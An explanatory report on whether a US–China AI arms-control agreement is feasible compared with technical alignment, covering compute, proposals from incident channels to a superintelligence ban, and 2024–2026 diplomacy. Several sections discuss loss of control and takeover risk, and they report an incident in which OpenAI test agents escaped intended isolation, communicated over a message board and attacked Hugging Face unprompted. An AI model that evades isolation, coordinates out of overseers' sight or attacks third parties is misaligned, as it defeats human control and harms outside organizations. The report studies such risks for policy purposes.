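# Whether a US–China AI arms-control agreement is feasible, compared with solving technical alignment

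## The two problems being compared

Many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies think that very capable AI systems could one day cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. People worried about this have proposed two broad ways to prevent it. The first is a political agreement between the United States and China to limit or slow the development of the most capable systems. The second is technical alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are.

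A US–China AI agreement would be a form of arms control, in which rivals agree to limits on building, testing, deploying or using a military or dual-use technology. AI is dual-use because it has both civilian and military uses. Such limits can fall well short of a ban. A pause would halt some class of AI development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing would use common rules to slow the advance of the most capable AI without necessarily stopping it.

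### Three claims

The debate turns on three claims, and a person can hold all of them at once.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, argues that Washington and Beijing could make AI arms-control agreements. It cites the history of arms control, in which shared extreme risks led even rival powers to cooperate.

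Another view is that such agreements are very hard to get. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper on a 2018 strategy meeting of the Foresight Institute, call coordination "itself a very hard problem" in the passage that recommends working on it. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, treats restraint between countries as the hardest case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He is more hopeful about rules within one country, because a government already has authority over the companies there and no equivalent body governs countries.

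The last claim compares the difficulty of avoiding a race with that of solving alignment. Much of the argument goes back to Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts. Grace's essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) caricatures a conversation in which people worried about AI spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, give up, and then dismiss the idea of stopping dangerous AI because they think it delusional to expect so many people to coordinate. Grace argues that it is "very non-obvious" that slowing AI down is a much larger task than designing safe versions of machines able to take over the world, and doing so before anyone builds dangerous ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that an agreement is easier.

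Grace (2026) leans further that way in *An easy coordination problem?* Grace asks what exactly stops Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all call AI a huge risk, from arranging a mutual pause, and what the obstacle is with China's leader. The post is almost entirely questions, so it shifts the burden of proof more than it settles anything.

### Frontier models and compute

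A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers start with random parameters and run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model's predictions fit the data slightly better. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements in ability increasingly come from this stage.

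All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The common unit for stocks of hardware is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same output as a mixed collection of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year since 2010. The growth came mainly from larger AI supercomputers. By 2025 the biggest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

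OpenAI's total computing capacity has recently grown at about the same pace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a seventeenfold rise. About half of the 2025 capacity went to research and training, and the rest to serving users.

Ideas and code are easy to copy and hide, but frontier AI developers also need many expensive chips, which come from a very specific supply chain. Carlsmith considers this dependence a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain AI.

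### Loss of control, and why a race might make it likelier

Developers influence a model's behavior only indirectly, by choosing its training data and what to reward. A system can therefore do what they want in every test and something else in a situation they never tried. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. The worry is greatest about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Writing in Time in 2023, Grace compared it to a species that is to humans as humans are to chimps, with goals that conflict with ours and the ability to pursue them unaided.

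Nobody knows how likely this is. In Grace's 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would have "extremely bad" effects, such as human extinction. The survey measured opinion and is old by the standards of the field, but it shows that the fear was common among people who build these systems.

Loss of control is also only one of the dangers under discussion. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report classes it as a malfunction, separate from malicious use and from broader effects such as those on jobs. Alignment mostly addresses malfunctions. A system that does what its user intends will also serve a malicious user, unless its developer has managed to prevent that. An agreement could in principle cover misuse too, so the two remedies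 are alternatives mainly for loss of control.

An AI race is competition in which each developer or country speeds up, and accepts more risk, for fear that a rival will get ahead. This can make loss of control more likely because it takes time to test a model, find out why it misbehaved and retrain it, and a company that expects a competitor to release first has a reason to cut this work short. Baker and colleagues argue that even well-meaning developers feel this pressure. They cite reports of companies that rushed products out or invested less in safety than they had promised, and they think lawmakers in both countries retreated from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind the other country. These cases are decent evidence that competition makes people less cautious, but they don't show how much danger this added.

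Grace's article in Time compares the worst version to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person reasons that a neighbor might sprint, so it would be better to sprint first and do it more carefully. Somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but Grace writes that in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

Others would rather the United States stay ahead of China in AI. In May 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, described two scenarios for 2028 and urged policymakers to aim for the one in which democracies hold a commanding lead. Its recommendations included tighter controls on Chinese labs' access to compute.

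### Why the United States and China

GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) reports that people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure behind it. Using a database of notable models, Dror Poleg finds that the two countries also account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. Based on those figures, an agreement between the two governments would cover almost everyone now able to build such a model.

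The United States has far more AI compute than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number. China's share of chips is larger than its share of compute because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers.

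One of the largest AI data centers in China, a Huawei campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has far less computing power than the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the Horinger buildings could handle, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was inside. They put the total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much. The uncertainty is wide, but even if Horinger is at the top of the estimated range, Colossus 2 is about eight times larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still leave it far behind Colossus 2.

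Set beside the total compute that each leading American developer was using at the end of 2025, Horinger looks smaller again:

| Developer or site | Estimated H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
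| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Huawei Horinger (November 2026) | 81,000 | 36,000–141,000 |

China's total is much harder to estimate because part of it was smuggled in. Epoch AI puts the smuggled amount through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That implies a total of around two million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. Domestic production will not close the gap soon, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

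The US also leads in spending. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only "several months or more", according to Brookings. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. The huge American lead in hardware has so far produced a fairly short lead in models, which is one reason neither side can treat the contest as over.

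The two industries also release their work differently. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the parameters private. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have mostly published open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and modify. American infrastructure helps these models spread. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the chips and cloud services behind America's advantage also give Chinese models a platform. This difference makes an agreement harder, because a government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded.

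The United States and China may not be competing for the same thing in AI. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) calls the race framework an oversimplification. Private investment drives American work and state planning drives Chinese work, and the United States leads in agentic models and tools while China leads in physical AI.

### What "feasible" can mean

Arguments about whether an agreement is feasible often go wrong because the word has at least three meanings.

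"Feasible" can mean technically possible: if both governments wanted limits, they could write rules that work and check that the other side obeys them. Baker and colleagues conclude, with qualifications, that this is possible. They found a plausible way around each practical obstacle they identified to verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement).

"Feasible" can mean *politically likely*, which depends on what leaders will choose. Current political attitudes are a poor guide to those choices. Carlsmith thinks that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Baker and colleagues recall how quickly governments cooperated after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. In both cases, cooperation required a shock, and nobody can control when another will happen.

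"Feasible" can also mean *achievable in time*, before the systems the agreement is supposed to govern exist. The same RAND paper is much less encouraging on this point. Many of the verification technologies it describes still need to be built or seriously tested, and they won't help if the danger arrives before they are ready.

So a diplomat who calls an agreement infeasible and an engineer who calls it feasible may not disagree. The same questions apply to alignment. A method has to exist, developers have to adopt it even when it costs them money or slows them down, and it has to be ready before the systems that need it.

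An agreement could also be feasible but undesirable. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or unwisely cede ground to authoritarian governments.

### "Harder" and "less worth working on"

In this report, the harder task is the one with the lower chance of success, but it can still be the better one to work on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement has a 10 percent chance of success and alignment a 50 percent chance, that the two chances are independent, and that either success would avert disaster. The agreement is harder. But if a year's work by some group could raise the chance of an agreement to 13 percent or the chance of alignment to 51 percent, the group would do more good by working on the agreement.

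The answer also depends on who is asking, because a machine-learning researcher and an arms-control negotiator would change those numbers by very different amounts. Grace made a related complaint in 2022 about people who reason on behalf of a vague "we", usually Americans or members of the AI safety community, and overlook what anyone else could do.

The distinction is just as useful for defending alignment research. Carlsmith supports significant effort toward restraint but disagrees that the safety community should all but abandon technical work to campaign for it. Carlsmith writes that a serious attempt to learn how to make AI safe is "extremely worth it", even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult.

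## What an agreement could require

The main proposals for a US–China agreement on AI, from least to most demanding, are talks with a phone line between ministries for incidents, limits on how governments use AI, shared safety tests and standards, limits on the pace of AI development, and a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. More demanding proposals require each government to give up more, and usually to let its rival see more. The two governments could adopt several of them at once.

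### Talks and an incident channel

The lightest obligation is to meet regularly and to warn the other side quickly when an AI system does something dangerous. Both governments have to commit some officials' time and accept some embarrassment. Each has little to check beyond whether the other attends the meetings and answers calls.

An incident channel would mainly reduce the danger that one government misreads an accident. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, at least 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) found a message board that let them communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack it. If the target had been a Chinese company, officials in Beijing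 could easily have mistaken the attack for an American operation.

Some people think the two governments should go no further than talks for now. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose regular exchanges between government technical experts. The experts would compare how they test for a short list of risks, such as help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also compare ways of reducing those risks, including alignment methods. The exchanges would not involve negotiation, and each government would take precautions for its own reasons, whatever the other did.

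MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude American export controls, China's open-weight models and Chinese access to the best American models from the agenda. They argue that Beijing would see American pressure to restrict China's open-weight models as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese industry. They also think it matters who attends. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

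The big advantage of this approach is that the talks can start without trust or inspectors, because neither side makes a promise it could break. They could help a country that is running a risk out of ignorance. If Chinese engineers learned how OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate, they could look for the same hole in their own systems. But the talks would do little about an AI race, because exchanging best practices wouldn't make a developer less afraid of losing.

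The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, also starts with talks but wants them to lead to pacing. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written ahead of talks planned for that September, proposes five deliverables:

1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, one serious enough to require pacing;
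3. a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and control;
5. a joint statement by Presidents Trump and Xi about misalignment and loss of control.

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by Chinese state television, which contrasted such threats with mere technological competition. The center wants to begin from this distinction, which China has already drawn. Agreeing on a definition seems to be the most important item on the list, because without one each side can dismiss any proposal to slow down as an attempt to win.

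The center argues that countries should publish alignment research, because a country that keeps the best method secret makes it more likely that somebody else will build an uncontrollable system. It thinks publishing could help even if only the United States did it, since Chinese developers might build the methods into their open-weight models. But methods for making a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so companies would disagree about which research to give away.

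### Limits on use

Governments could also promise not to hand certain decisions to AI, or not to use it for certain purposes. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this a good model for future understandings, because neither leader's restraint depended on the other's. Diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The two governments could make the same promise about other major military decisions, such as whether to launch a large conventional attack. They could also forbid the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Sina reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks an agreement on such plainly dangerous uses may be achievable.

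The US and China would each give up almost nothing by promising to require human approval for nuclear strikes, because neither wants software to start a nuclear war. The same promise would be a bigger sacrifice in conventional war, where a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. To check compliance, each side would have to inspect the other's command systems, which neither is likely to allow. So limits on use will probably hold best where both governments would follow them anyway. These limits reduce the danger that a software error starts or widens a war.

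Limits on use do very little about loss of control, because they bind the officials who decide what to delegate to a machine, and loss of control begins with something that no official decided. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no military role, and OpenAI was only testing them. The attack would have happened even if both governments had kept every promise about nuclear and military decisions.

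Requiring a human to approve any missile launch might help a little, because a system that had escaped control would then have one less weapon. But a very capable system might deceive that human or do its damage through computer networks instead. Limits on use also leave both countries free to train ever more capable models as fast as they like.

### Shared tests, disclosure and security standards

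Under shared standards, developers in both countries would run the same safety tests, disclose the results, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. American proposals for domestic law show what the tests could cover. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In its framework for advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) adds that developers should publish a summary of the results for each risk.

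The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

Each side would have to delay releases and reveal some secrets, since a thorough report on what a model can do is also useful to a rival. The timing of the tests would affect which side is burdened more. A test before publication would most affect Chinese companies, which mostly publish open-weight models, while a test before internal use would affect American companies more, because some of them hold back very capable models. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos to the public, because the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

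OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. To catch such cases, inspectors would need to see unreleased models and records of what those models had done.

Shared tests would help most against misuse, because a tester can measure fairly directly whether a model helps somebody write malicious code. They would help less against loss of control, because a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well elsewhere. They also would not limit the speed of development.

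### The *Pacing the Frontier* statement

The modern debate about pacing mostly starts from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that employees of frontier AI companies published in July. It asks the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." In automated AI development, AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to this, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They add that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

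One early version of the statement had 1,171 signatures. By mid-September the number was nearly 1,400, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A count quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives the numbers by company in late July:

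| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The employee totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Mowshowitz also notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories don't ask anybody to slow down now, and they don't define pacing, propose a speed or set a date. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, complained that the wording was too soft. He objected, for example, that "security measures" would be useless against machines that were improving themselves.

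OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI might eventually accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither endorsement committed the company to slowing down. Both companies paused training on new models after their models hacked other organizations in July, but the Center for American Progress reports that they largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

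So the statement is good evidence that many people who build frontier models, including some of the most senior, want the option of slowing down. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a slowdown, because signing required very little of them.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further that September and called for slower AI development now. Amodei's first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet.

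Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the process of training them.
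2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sina adds that the evaluators could publish their main findings, and that the company could remove material only for narrow reasons such as security, law or trade secrets. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can break out of common sandboxes (closed test environments) would need to pass a matching alignment test before release. Competitors who agree to slow down look a lot like a cartel, so Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow antitrust exemption.

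Amodei ranks four goals for coordination with China from easiest to hardest. The first is a ban on plainly dangerous uses, which may be possible, and the second is common tests before release. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he compares to the Cold War SALT treaties on nuclear weapons and considers hard but at the edge of what is possible. He considers the fourth, a full pause, almost unrealistic in the short term because each side would gain so much by breaking it.

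### How much time pacing could buy

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes Amodei as arguing that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the amount of their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, a Chinese project could pull ahead, skip the safety work and perhaps give China military dominance. Bauschard objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in models would lead to military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and much else.

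Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. But Sina puts the gap between the Chinese model Kimi K3 and two leading American models at about four to ten months. By that estimate, American companies would gain less than a year even if they used up their whole lead. To get two years, the United States would have to either persuade China to slow down too or hold China back, for instance by denying it chips.

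In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for coordination with China on AI safety together with firm export controls. He also describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Several company leaders backed the September essay. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed publicly on the day it appeared, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. The actual commitments are narrower:

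- Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them.
- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would bring in such evaluators too.
- Anthropic promised in November that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed the main training run for a new model by at least six weeks.

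Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and evaluators whom a company has invited in don't have that backing. This seems right about evaluators on their own, but Amodei wants governments to require them, and in November he added that the government should be able to block the training or deployment of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

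The November commitments also look small next to the problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate what each would achieve. The median results were:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| A 14-day wait after each frontier model, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks |
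| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes | About 2 months |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on the group's assumptions, but the order of magnitude is probably informative. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

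Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes that careful choices can make the risks "very small." Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.

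### What a speed limit would measure

A treaty would need an exact rule, and nobody has settled on one. Leicht and Singer write that the industry must first define "paced" development, then decide how to check it, and that the government must then support it. They mention limits on what models can do, on how companies use their compute, and on how they divide resources between serving customers and building new systems.

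Rules based on dangerous capabilities, like Amodei's checkpoints, address the danger most directly. But somebody has to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards are good enough, and Lifland expects constant disputes because the science of risk assessment is immature. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the compute that a company may use for AI research. To check this, an inspector would need to know what the chips in each data center were doing.

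A waiting period is simple to state, but an inspector would have to know when a model finished training and whether anybody was using it for research. It would also burden the leader most, currently the United States, because it applies to models that advance the frontier.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a much cruder limit, on how many gigawatts of new data centers the United States and China build. The reasoning is that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. Large data centers are hard to hide, as the satellite estimates of Huawei's Horinger campus show, but limits that are easy to see from outside tend to track the danger less closely. A cap on new construction would do nothing about better algorithms or the chips already running. If both countries could add the same amount, the cap would also preserve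 much of America's lead in compute, and China would want something in return.

Whatever the rule, a serious slowdown would have to cover both the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop "under the same conditions" and be able to verify that the others had stopped. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis concluding that both countries would therefore have to take part.

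### A ban on building superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI published the most detailed draft of a ban in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that stops work toward superintelligence until that work can proceed without catastrophic risk. The ban has no fixed end date. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

Under the draft's central rule, members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training would have its own limit, since developers could otherwise keep improving an old model. Frontier developers had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, so the draft would keep new training runs well below the current frontier.

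To enforce these limits, members would register and monitor any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold is low so that a group with a small unregistered cluster could make little progress. If an H100 averages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, about 40 percent of its peak, one chip would need about 79 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, and 16 chips would need about five years. OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could do the same work in under half an hour.

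A compute limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, because developers can then build equally capable systems with fewer operations. The draft therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is probably the draft's most intrusive part. Ideas are much easier to hide than chips, so inspectors would have to monitor what scientists study.

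Members could act against countries that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement, using measures from economic pressure to, as a last resort, force. A member could leave after giving notice, but if it then resumed the prohibited work, it would face the same measures as any outsider. The right to leave is deliberately limited because one country that left and built superintelligence could defeat the agreement's purpose.

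The United States would give up its lead at the frontier, and American companies would lose much of the return they expect on their large investments. China would give up its chance to catch up and would have to open its data centers and laboratories to monitoring. In exchange, an effective ban would remove the danger of losing control of superintelligence for as long as the ban lasted. It would do less to prevent the misuse of existing models.

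The draft says it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concedes that the political will does not yet exist. Amodei's objection to a pause applies even more strongly to a ban. A ban will seem absurdly restrictive to someone who expects alignment to take one more year of careful work, but people who expect it to take decades may think no weaker agreement is worth signing.

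### The five levels compared

| Level | Obligation | Main cost to the United States | Main cost to China | What each side must observe | Danger it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talks and an incident channel | Meet regularly and report dangerous incidents quickly | Embarrassment and some information about failures | The same | Whether the other side attends and answers | Misreading an accident as an attack |
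| 2. Limits on use | Keep humans in charge of nuclear and major military decisions; forbid uses such as biological weapons | Some speed in war | The same | Military command systems and weapons programs | War by software error; some misuse |
| 3. Shared tests and standards | Run common tests, disclose results, report incidents and secure models | Delays, and secrets about unreleased models | Delays, and less freedom to publish open-weight models | Test results, unreleased models and incident records | Misuse, and malfunctions that tests can detect |
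| 4. Pacing | Obey a common limit on frontier development or automated AI research | Part of its lead, and later benefits from AI | A slower attempt to catch up, and later benefits from AI | Data centers, what their chips are doing and how developers use new models | Loss of control, if researchers use the time well |
| 5. Ban on superintelligence | Stop large training runs and dangerous research; register chips | Its lead at the frontier and much of its companies' expected return | Its chance to catch up, and much of its secrecy | Nearly all large chip clusters, and AI researchers' work | Loss of control of superintelligence |

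## What the United States and China have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. According to the United States, they had also agreed that humans must take part in other major military decisions. These promises are at the two lowest levels of agreement, which are talks and limits on use. The two governments had not agreed on shared tests, a limit on the pace of development, or a ban.

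### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The Biden administration had to push to get AI safety onto the agenda. Julian Gewirtz, a former official in that administration, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing was unenthusiastic at first but gradually realized that talking had no major downside. U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as the first government-to-government dialogue on AI between the two countries.

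The dialogue stalled because the delegations wanted different things. The American technical experts came to discuss the most extreme risks in detail. The Chinese foreign policy officials mainly wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington. The meeting produced no joint text, so neither side made a commitment.

That November, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the promise in the same terms as American accounts do, which makes it one of the best-established points of agreement. The promise is still vague, because a president who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning is formally in control. Neither side can inspect how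 the other would make the decision.

Fudan's researchers write that the second round of talks never made it onto the agenda after Trump returned to office in early 2025. Gewirtz attributes this to Washington, where Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, but the AI dialogue remained stalled.

### Beijing, May 2026

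Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. On May 19, China's Foreign Ministry said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no agenda, date or list of participants. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos about a month before the visit, and Gewirtz thinks the model changed minds in the Trump administration because it showed officials that dangerous capabilities already existed.

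The two governments described the purpose differently. Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke broadly of promoting AI's development and improving its governance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models." Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." Fudan's researchers point out that Bessent's version shifted attention from the two governments' own use of AI to terrorists and criminals, whom both can safely denounce. A protocol with common standards could have reached level 3, but neither government published one.

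### Washington, September 2026

In July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in talks before Xi's September visit, and that China was still deciding which ministry should take part. Both countries ended up using their trade negotiators. Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end.

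The United States proposed at the meeting that the two countries notify each other of AI safety incidents, according to *中美经贸磋商新增AI议题，清华学者：AI管控须坚持对等原则* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the broadcaster that the idea was technically workable if the two sides first agreed on what to report and who would contact whom. He thought it could become their first real mechanism for managing an AI crisis.

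Scholars had done preparatory work in unofficial talks. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI since October 2019, according to 肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Sun says participants in such talks had already discussed incident notification.

Xi was in the United States from September 23 to 25. The governments then published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together:

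| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two governments' texts match in substance, so the agreement is not just one side's spin. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Since the two accounts differ even on this term, an agreement that only one government has described deserves some caution.

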